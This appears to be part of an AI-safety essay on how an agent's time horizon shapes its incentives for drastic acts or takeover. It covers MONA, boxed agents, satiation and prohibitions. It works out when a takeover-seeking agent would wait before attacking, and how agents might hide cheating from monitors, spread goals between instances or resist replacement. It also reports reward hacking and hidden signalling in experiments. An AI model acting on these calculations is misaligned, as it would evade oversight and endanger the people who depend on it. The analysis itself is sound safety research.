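An agent may not know how likely replacement is. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes Peter Sozou's result that one natural kind of uncertainty about a constant risk produces hyperbolic discounting, the pattern researchers commonly fit to human choices. The longer an agent survives, the more likely it is that the risk was low all along, so the agent discounts the distant future less steeply than the near future. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) points out that such an agent's preferences may change over time.

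Uncertainty about the chance of replacement can also change the decision. An agent that knows it faces an 11% chance of replacement per step chooses the act, which is worth about 10.5 to it, over cooperating, which is worth 9.1. If it instead thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, which also averages 11%, cooperating is worth 27.5 and the act only 14.6, so it cooperates. Cooperating is worth more in this case because the agent may have a long future to lose.

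None of this applies to an agent whose aims lie outside its own rewards. Replacement threatens those aims only if the agent's successor would not share them. In that case, the agent has to decide how long to wait before it loses the chance to act. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a general rule that an agent should wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate and act when the two become equal.

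Suppose an agent cares only about a successful takeover, and its chance of success starts at zero and rises by one percentage point per step. If it has a 5% chance of being replaced at each step, it should wait about 20 steps and then make an attempt with about a 20% chance of success. By then, another step would improve its chance by only a twentieth, which no longer outweighs the risk of replacement. With a 1% chance of replacement per step, it should wait about 100 steps, when it would be almost certain to succeed. Keeping such an agent in service for longer would therefore delay its attempt but make the attempt more likely to succeed.

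### Harvesting a species to extinction

Fisheries economists have argued for decades about a similar choice. In the 1960s James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a fishery's sole owner, however impatient, would never reduce the fish population below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a sole owner could profit from driving a species to extinction.

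Two conditions have to hold for an owner to profit most from wiping out a stock of animals. First, even the last animals must be worth more than they cost to catch. Second, the owner must be impatient enough. In the simplest case, where scarcity does not raise the cost of catching fish, this means the owner's discount rate has to exceed the rate at which a small population grows, as Munro and Sumaila (2015) explain in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*. An owner who can earn 25% elsewhere does better to sell the whole stock and invest the money than to leave the stock growing at 10%.

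Clark's own condition is stricter and allows for costs that rise as the animals become scarce. It requires the discount rate to exceed roughly twice the growth rate. *The Development of the Economics of Fisheries* (Mitchell, 1993) gives the exact condition for yearly harvests, which is that 1 plus the interest rate must exceed the square of the yearly growth factor. Clark applied this to blue whales, assuming their numbers grew by 10% a year. Since 1.1² = 1.21, killing them all would pay at interest rates above 21%.

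In Clark's result, extreme impatience does not make owners safe, because they can start fishing at once. Likewise, if the drastic act needed no preparation (d = 0), every agent with a discount factor below about 0.96 would choose it.

The main objection to Clark is that his first condition rarely holds. Sinn (1982) argues in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* that for fish scattered across an ocean, the cost of catching one more rises without limit as the stock disappears. The cost may stay low for fish that swim in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy. Mitchell criticises Clark for assuming constant prices and costs, since whales would take longer to find as their numbers fell.

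In 2007 Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn examined four fisheries in the Pacific and Australia. According to the University of Washington, they found that fishing would start losing money long before the fish ran out. Clark and his colleagues disputed this in a reply that Munro and Sumaila describe. In the model that Grafton's team used, whether fishing a stock to extinction can ever pay depends on how the catch responds to fishing effort and to the number of fish left. For one of the four fisheries, the team's own estimates fell exactly on the boundary between the cases where it can pay and those where it can't.

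The drastic act may have the same weakness, because it gives a steady reward of 3 per step until everything fails at once. A power grid without its engineers would probably deteriorate before it failed. If the reward fell by 0.3 at each step, from 3 to 0.3, the dangerous range would shrink from 8–29 steps to 8–16.

But a low discount rate does not always protect the fish. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that if a population is already close to the smallest size that can survive, even a patient owner may do best to harvest it to extinction, because recovery would take so long. A patient AI might likewise give up on a badly damaged society. If a war meant that cooperation would yield no reward for 75 steps, while the reward for the act stayed the same, an agent that counted rewards over 100 steps would choose the act, because it would yield 30 in total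 and cooperation only 25.

### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson found the same connection between time horizon and restraint in rulers. In 1920s China, most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to roving bandits, even though he taxed them heavily. Olson explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, so nobody has a reason to produce much. A "stationary bandit" taxes the same people every year, so he gains by leaving them enough to make work worthwhile and by protecting them from other thieves.

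This restraint disappears if the ruler expects to lose power soon. An autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, the ruler should leave it alone only if he expects to rule for at least 13 years. Olson writes that an autocrat with no reason to consider his country's future output becomes a roving bandit.

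Olson thinks this helps explain why people once valued dynasties. A king who cares about his heir plans beyond his own lifetime, which benefits his subjects. Developers could try something similar by assuring an AI that its successor will share its aims, which would give the AI a reason to leave the infrastructure intact.

But unlike a king, who always needs subjects to tax, an AI might eventually be able to do without people. A longer horizon would then make a takeover more attractive to it. Even a patient stationary bandit is hardly benevolent. He raises taxes until any further increase would reduce his revenue, and an AI that spared people because it needed them might treat them no better.

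Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions Olson's assumption that a stationary bandit acts like a profit-maximising business, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both held power for decades, and their long horizons did not stop them from doing enormous damage to their own countries.

### What the model leaves out

The agent in the model wants only to get as much reward as possible. If it also cared about people, that concern could outweigh the extra reward from the act. If it wanted destruction, the act could be attractive at any time horizon. An agent whose desire for reward could be satisfied would also choose differently. The model also leaves out how people might respond. They might notice the agent's preparations and cut off its access, or offer it better terms.

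The dangerous range covers a few minutes of work if one step is a command, and one to four weeks if one step is a day. Nobody knows realistic values for the step length or the other numbers, so the model cannot show whether any current AI falls within the range.

The model also assumes that the agent knows how long the infrastructure will last. Suppose an agent that counts 100 steps believes the power stations will run for 50 steps without people, when they will run for only 10. It expects 150 from the act and 100 from cooperating, so it acts, and gets 30. With the same horizon, it would have cooperated if it had known how much it depended on the engineers.

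## Whether short-sightedness lasts and whether it can be kept

The worked model kept each agent's horizon fixed. A real agent's horizon could change during training or use, and most of the pressures researchers have described would lengthen it.

### Punishment and patience

In the 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex tries to seize control too early, and Magma's staff catch it. The easiest response is to give the attempt a large negative reward and continue training. Cotra expected this to make Alex more patient. Alex would learn to avoid anything that people might discover and punish, but a swift, successful coup would still bring the most reward because nobody could punish Alex afterwards. The story assumes that Magma takes only basic precautions, and Cotra considered it simplified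 in many ways.

A model that seems more patient may only have become better at hiding. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to cheat. Each cheat earns 1 if nobody ever catches it and loses 5 if somebody does. Monitors would catch 30 of the 100 on the same day, and an audit a month later would catch another 40.

| Agent | Total with monitors only | Total with monitors and the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats at every chance | −80 | −320 |
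| Cheats whenever the monitors would miss it | 70 | −170 |
| Cheats only when the audit would miss it too | 30 | 30 |
| Never cheats | 0 | 0 |

With monitors alone, training favours an agent that hides its cheating from them, which it can do without caring about the future. When there is also an audit, the agent that does best takes into account what the audit might find next month. Even that agent might have learned which cheats to avoid without caring about next month. In both cases, some form of cheating does better than honesty.

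*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI that penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning and often went on cheating. This is good evidence that punishment can produce concealment, but it isn't evidence of patience, because hiding the plans avoided the penalty straight away.

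Mallen's January essay for Redwood Research explains how punishment might also lengthen the horizon. Developers catch a reward-seeker, perhaps because it clumsily tried to manipulate the scoring system, and train the model until signs of reward-seeking disappear. They may end up with a reward-seeker that is no longer fooled by their tests, or with an influence-seeker, which gives up reward when taking it would get the model withdrawn. Keeping the tests out of training doesn't fully solve this, because other changes to training can also teach a model to avoid detection. Mallen thinks competition will tempt developers to take the risk, since the alternatives are to release a visibly flawed model or fall behind.

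The influence-seeker looks further ahead than the reward-seeker it replaced, but perhaps not much further than the selection requires. Mallen considers an interest in influence decades from now more typical of a schemer. Neither Mallen nor Cotra reports an experiment measuring how far ahead a model looked before and after this kind of training, so the claim that it selects for patience is still only a plausible argument.

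### Goals that spread between instances

A model's motives could also change after training, while many instances are working at once. Mallen's May essay for Redwood Research considers what happens if one instance starts to pursue an ambitious long-term goal. This might happen by chance, or because somebody gave the instance a task so large that it seemed to call for drastic measures. It needs to happen only once. If a company runs 20,000 tasks a day and one instance in 100,000 forms such a goal, the chance of a month without a case is about 1 in 400.

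The instance could then pass on its goal through memory files, chat channels, shared code or further training. Long-term goals are more likely to spread this way, because almost any of them is easier to achieve with more instances working on it. An instance that wants only its current reward gains nothing by persuading later instances to want their own.

Whether the goal spreads depends on how many other instances each affected instance converts. Suppose an affected instance leaves a note that 40 others read, and 2% of them adopt the goal. Each case then leads to 0.8 new ones on average, so the outbreak dies out after about five cases. If 60 read the note, each case leads to 1.2 new ones, and the twentieth round would add about 38 cases. Developers could therefore stop the spread without preventing every first case. Mallen suggests limiting the channels that people can't read, paraphrasing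 some of the messages, and checking the model's motives throughout its use, not only at the start.

There is little evidence for such spreading. Mallen's example is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X, but that was a character trait and involved no long-term plan. The case of the OpenAI agents that left one another passwords and strategies shows that the channels exist and that agents use them, but not that one agent changed what another wanted. Mallen also concedes that long-term goals may not give an agent the strongest reason to shape later motives. An agent with firm scruples, for example, would have its own reason to resist a note urging it to drop them.

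Continued training during use limits drift, because an agent that neglects its tasks for a private goal will score badly. But an agent can usually do its tasks well and wait for an occasional opportunity to pursue such a goal.

### Reflection

An agent might also abandon a short-term goal after thinking about it. Mallen gives two reasons in the January essay for Redwood Research. First, if an agent has a strong wish for current reward and a weak wish for something lasting, only the lasting wish gives it a reason to protect its future influence. Second, "reward" is a poor guide in unfamiliar situations, such as when an AI completely controls its own scoring or has to decide what to do with other stars.

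Mallen thinks an instance running secretly on its developer's computers would be especially likely to change its goals, because it would have plenty of time to think without supervision. It would also have already broken the rules, and people would eventually find out unless it stopped them. This might push its thinking towards open conflict.

The outcome of reflection is hard to predict, and it need not be bad. An agent that learned to seek reward but also acquired some honesty and kindness might rely more on those traits once it was sure that nobody was scoring it, in which case its longer horizon would come with a better motive.

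### How long it might last

These pressures would lengthen an agent's horizon by different amounts. Longer training episodes add hours or days, while audits and selection for continued use could add months. A goal that spreads between instances or comes from reflection might extend the horizon indefinitely.

Short-sightedness therefore seems more likely to last until AI systems can do catastrophic damage than until they can survive it. If Christiano is right that a takeover might be possible within a year, developers would have time for only a few more rounds of catching and punishing before then. A self-sufficient AI is probably several years away even on Cotra's estimates, and decades away on Lee's, so horizons would have much more time to grow. Slightly longer horizons would not necessarily be safer, since intermediate horizons were the most dangerous in the worked model.

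Mallen also doubts that AIs capable of taking over will still be seeking reward or something close to it. Apart from competition and reflection, the May essay mentions that developers may by then have so much AI labour that they can design a new model's thinking directly, instead of rewarding its behaviour and seeing what motives result. They could then choose to give the model a short horizon.

### Approval in place of future reward

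Developers today do not usually train agents for short horizons. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), language agents that learn from checkable results typically receive a reward only at the end of an episode, with a discount factor of 1. The first action then gets full credit for a success hours later. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. Researchers at Google DeepMind designed it to prevent multi-step cheating, including kinds that no human would recognise.

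Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its return. The new method instead uses

rₜ + Aₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at the present step and Aₜ is the approval, a supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The supervisor makes this estimate without waiting to see what the action leads to. The algorithm reinforces the action by rₜ + Aₜ, and nothing that happens at later steps changes that amount. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, as long as the supervisor can see why each step is worth taking.

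In the data-centre case, a supervisor who understood the pumps would disapprove of the override immediately, so training would not have to wait thirty days for the pumps to fail. Early correction is an advantage in preventing self-defeating harm, because nobody would be left to correct the agent afterwards, but it works only if the supervisor foresees the harm.

The researchers prove a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could do better by setting that quantity directly. When an ordinary agent acts, it has a control incentive over the present and all later states and rewards. An agent under the new method has one only over the present state, reward and approval, because later rewards do not appear in what it maximises. This agent still has an incentive to mislead the supervisor about the present step. Because the theorem concerns what training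 rewards, it can't rule out a model that carries out a long cheat for some other reason, such as a character it acquired earlier.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An evaluator rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made the program trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with approval earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times.

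In another setting, a model reviewed loan applications. It had to rewrite each one without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version alone. The researchers invented the data so that the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and both methods kept the average penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

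The ordinary model still passed the applicant's nationality to itself through its tone. It described a Welsh woman as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", and an English woman with identical finances as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with approval was unaffected and scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

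In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary model still hid it, so the monitor did not cause this secrecy. The researchers suspect that the model already had a habit of not mentioning nationality.

The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the original results for a neural network and adds a small experiment in which the approval was less reliable:

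| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| *MONA* with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| *MONA* with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath replaced the perfect supervisor with two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to be part of the cheat. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The agent never cheated, but it also seldom did the task, so it had few opportunities to cheat. The result comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might produce either a more useful agent or one that cheats.

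### What approval can't prevent

The method does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers think such cheats are usually easier to detect, and advise choosing steps small enough for a supervisor to judge accurately. Each step must also be too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous within it, which could mean very small steps for a very capable agent. If overriding the pump limit takes one command, protection depends entirely on the supervisor's judgement of that command.

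The approval also must not depend on what happens next. In one version of the loan experiment, the supervisor showed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through its tone again, because the copy picked up the signal. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the hidden signal and correctly predicted a good score, since the supervisor would unknowingly reward the trick.

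This makes the method expensive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, reports that judging each step of a mathematical solution produced a significantly better reward model than judging only the answer, but required 800,000 human labels. Much of the later research it covers is on getting judgements of each step without paying people. Some of the cheaper methods calculate them from the task's outcome, which would bring back the incentive that the approval was meant to remove.

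Training an agent on approval also makes it less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where it played a move that experts first took for a blunder. A supervisor would probably have disapproved of that move, so an agent trained on approval would be unlikely to learn it. The researchers accept this loss for future systems that people can't evaluate, but do not recommend the method for today's systems.

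Developers could compromise by counting actual rewards for the next few steps and using a supervisor's approval after that. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made the cheat more likely, but when the approval was unreliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Developers with unreliable supervisors would be under the most pressure to lengthen the horizon, but they are also the least able to notice if the agent uses it to cheat.

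### The boxed myopic agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, use a physical barrier to enforce the agent's short horizon. Their theoretical agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. It cares only about reward in the present episode, which ends when the operator leaves. The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of the episode's reward, so power over the outside world is no use to it.

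This works only if the agent believes that events outside can't affect its reward. The agent considers a huge collection of possible models of the world and revises their probabilities as it observes more. At the start of each episode, it uses the most probable model to choose the plan that should earn the most reward. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that the agent can learn from them. The chance of this is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn, up to a maximum of 1, and falls as the agent becomes less uncertain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while asking for help less and less. They also show that its model of the world eventually reflects that events outside can't affect its reward.

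The first result assumes that the true description of the world, and of the mentor's behaviour, is somewhere in the agent's collection. To guarantee this, the collection has to be so large that no real computer could run the agent. The second result also needs an assumption about memory. Two models can fit everything that has happened so far but differ on what would happen if somebody interfered. For example, the reward could be whatever the operator enters, or it could be whatever the computer's memory later contains, which somebody outside could alter. An agent that believed the second model could benefit from outside help. The agent therefore favours models that need less memory, and the proof assumes, roughly, that models in which the outside world matters need more. The researchers tested this assumption empirically but have not proved it.

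The guarantee also applies only in the long run. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the work, offers only informal reasons to trust the agent before it has learned enough.

Commenters raised more practical objections in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of the proposal. The operator is inside the room, so the agent has a strong incentive to manipulate them. In Wei Dai's example, an operator describes their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, the agent gets more reward by saying no, because the episode ends if the operator leaves for the hospital. Christiano was mainly concerned that the agent would give answers that look good to a person instead of answers that are good, and that its users would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen replied that the setup could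 be improved, for example by scoring the agent on whether its answers helped the operator predict facts about the outside world.

Self-defeating harm could still happen with the box, because the box removes the agent's reason to shape the outside world but leaves the agent indifferent to that world. If the operator asks for a new control system for the power grid, the agent will produce one that looks excellent until the door opens. The agent has no reason to include a fatal flaw, but it also has no reason to check for one. Nobody could put the data-centre agent in such a box, because its job is to act on the outside world.

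### Smaller assignments

A less demanding measure is to give agents smaller jobs. Mallen's May essay for Redwood Research contrasts an agent told to advance the frontier of AI with many agents that each get a small budget to improve one part of the training process. A reward-seeker with a small job takes fewer actions, so it has fewer chances to do something drastic, and it has less to gain from doing so. The work would suffer, much as it does in a bureaucracy where no office is responsible for the whole. Mallen thinks companies might accept this if ambitious assignments had already led to enough blatant misconduct.

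Dividing the work limits what an agent can achieve through a long plan, but not the damage it can do with one action. If the agent responsible for tonight's computation can still override the pumps, shortening its assignment from a month to an evening increases the danger, because the agent no longer has a reason to care whether the pumps work next week. Whoever shortens an agent's assignment therefore also has to reduce its access.

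Separate jobs also make it easier to have one copy of a model watch another. A schemer might let another copy's attack through because both have the same goal. A reward-seeking monitor seeks only its own score, so it will normally report what it sees. This fails if the attack is subtle enough that people wouldn't reward the monitor for reporting it, or if the attacker convincingly promises the monitor a later reward. In a January essay, Mallen suggests deleting the monitor's records after each check, so that nobody can later reward that decision.

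### Satisfying cheap preferences

If an agent wants something that costs almost nothing, developers could provide it. Mallen proposes giving such agents most of what they want for as long as they appear to cooperate, and calls this satiation.

Suppose an agent earns 0.4 out of 1 for honest work, 1 for cheating successfully, and 0 for getting caught. The agent gains by cheating whenever the chance of being caught is below 60%. Suppose instead that the developers give 0.9 for cooperating and only the last 0.1 depends on performance. Honest work then earns 0.94, so the agent gains by cheating only if the chance of being caught is below 6%.

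Satiation directly addresses the problem of an agent that has nothing to lose because it expects to fail. At eleven o'clock, with half the computation still to do, the data-centre agent would have a reward of 0.9 to protect. The nearest thing to a test is Anthropic's replay of the research model whose target had shut down. When the model could abandon the task without penalty, it did so every time. The replay removed a penalty instead of adding a reward, but the principle is similar.

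In the same example, developers might lose some of the agent's effort, because improving from 0.4 to perfect work now earns it only 0.06 more reward instead of 0.6. A pure reward-seeker should still try as hard as it can for that 0.06, but a real model with mixed motives might not. If one of those motives is to be helpful, though, the model might do better work once it stops focusing on its score. That would be most valuable in safety research, where good work is hard to distinguish from work that only looks good.

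Satisfying one of an agent's wishes also gives its other wishes more influence over what it does. If an agent cares mainly about reward and slightly about long-term power, then once its reward is secure, it has only power left to pursue. It would probably be cautious, because it would still have something to lose if people caught it. Mallen describes a similar change in an influence-seeker that has passed inspection and can't gain much more influence soon. A weak interest in the distant future could then start to guide its decisions. Developers might offer it a "retirement package", which would let it do as it liked with its own weights in an isolated data centre. But they would then need another model to do the work, and that model might not accept such an offer.

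The agent also has to believe the promise. Developers who test models with fake offers or describe rewards dishonestly will find it harder to be believed once models can remember earlier dealings. The arrangement works only while the agent trusts people more than it trusts its own chances of seizing control. Mallen therefore regards satiation as a way to get agents to cooperate for longer, but it would not keep a vastly more capable agent under control.

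Mallen and Anders Woodruff suggest preparing for this during training. If imperfect rewards are going to give a model some bad motive, developers could try to make it a harmless one, such as an easily satisfied wish for a high score that doesn't change when the model reflects on it and responds only to offers from the developers. The risk is that a model trained on so much material about seeking scores will seek them more often and more competently.

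### The foresight dilemma

These measures all aim to keep the agent's horizon short or make a short horizon safer. Developers could instead train the agent to care about long-term outcomes. They might revise its rewards after an audit. They might also reward it today based on tomorrow's forecast of a distant result, and judge each forecast against the next one. Mallen warns that such an agent might also respond to other people's promises of distant rewards, and that cheating on a long-term measure could do more damage than cheating on a short-term one.

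A more general problem is that foresight gives an agent a future to lose, which restrains it but also gives it a reason to seek control over that future. Suppose the developers teach the data-centre agent to value every computation it will complete over the next year. It now respects the pump limit, but it also has a reason to prevent its owners from closing the data centre, to resist replacement, and to acquire spare pumps and perhaps its own supply of electricity. As the agent learns to manage without people, the restraint weakens while the reason to seek control remains.

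One solution might be to give the agent a concern for other people's future instead of its own. Suppose it subtracts a fraction w of any harm to others from its reward in the present episode, no matter when the harm occurs. If the override earns 1 unit of reward and the closure of the data centre would do 50 units of harm to its customers, the agent refrains as long as w is above 0.02, even if it doesn't care whether it is still running next month. This would also restrain a self-sufficient AI, which has no selfish reason to protect anybody.

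Yet an agent that wants to reduce harm can still find power useful. If it believes that its owners will run the data centre badly, it may conclude that customers would be safer if it took charge. Cotra also doubts that training would reliably produce a concern for reducing harm. Human evaluators sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood over an unwelcome truth, so a model that was always straightforwardly benevolent would lose reward. A benevolent model could avoid this by giving evaluators the answers they reward, but then it would behave exactly like a model with quite different aims, and training could not favour one over the other.

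A firm prohibition avoids part of this problem. The agent would refuse any action that it expects to bring down the infrastructure people depend on, whatever the reward. It would have to foresee the consequences of its actions in order to obey, but it wouldn't need any goals for the future. Because the rule covers only what the agent itself does, it gives the agent no reason to seize the grid from careless engineers, whereas a goal of minimising the number of blackouts would. Training the agent on a supervisor's approval of each step could help to teach such a rule, since the supervisor would do the long-term thinking and the agent would have no later reward to plan for.

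Cotra is sceptical here too. Many people would refuse to steal or kill for personal gain but would still join an uprising against rulers who controlled every part of their lives. An AI might likewise keep most of its moral rules and rebel anyway, perhaps while trying to limit the casualties. An AI would leave people fully in control only if it had an extreme respect for rules, which she compares to Stockholm syndrome. The objection is strongest when human control frustrates an agent's own interests. A short-sighted agent that already gets what it wants has much less reason to rebel. Never destroying the power grid is also a less demanding requirement than obeying people in everything.

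A prohibition works only if the agent still follows it when it acts. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to leave outside systems alone lost much of its effect within three turns. Instructions in a prompt are probably weaker than rules that a model has learned thoroughly in training, but even such a rule would not stop an agent that believed the power grid was simulated.

The rule also needs a threshold, because almost any action on a power grid carries some risk. Suppose the agent refuses any step with more than a 1% chance of causing a collapse. A plan of 100 steps, each with an independent 0.9% chance, never breaks the rule but has about a 60% chance of causing a collapse. The developers could instead set a limit for the whole assignment. The agent would then have to track the risk it had already taken, and the developers would have to decide when one assignment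 ends and the next begins.
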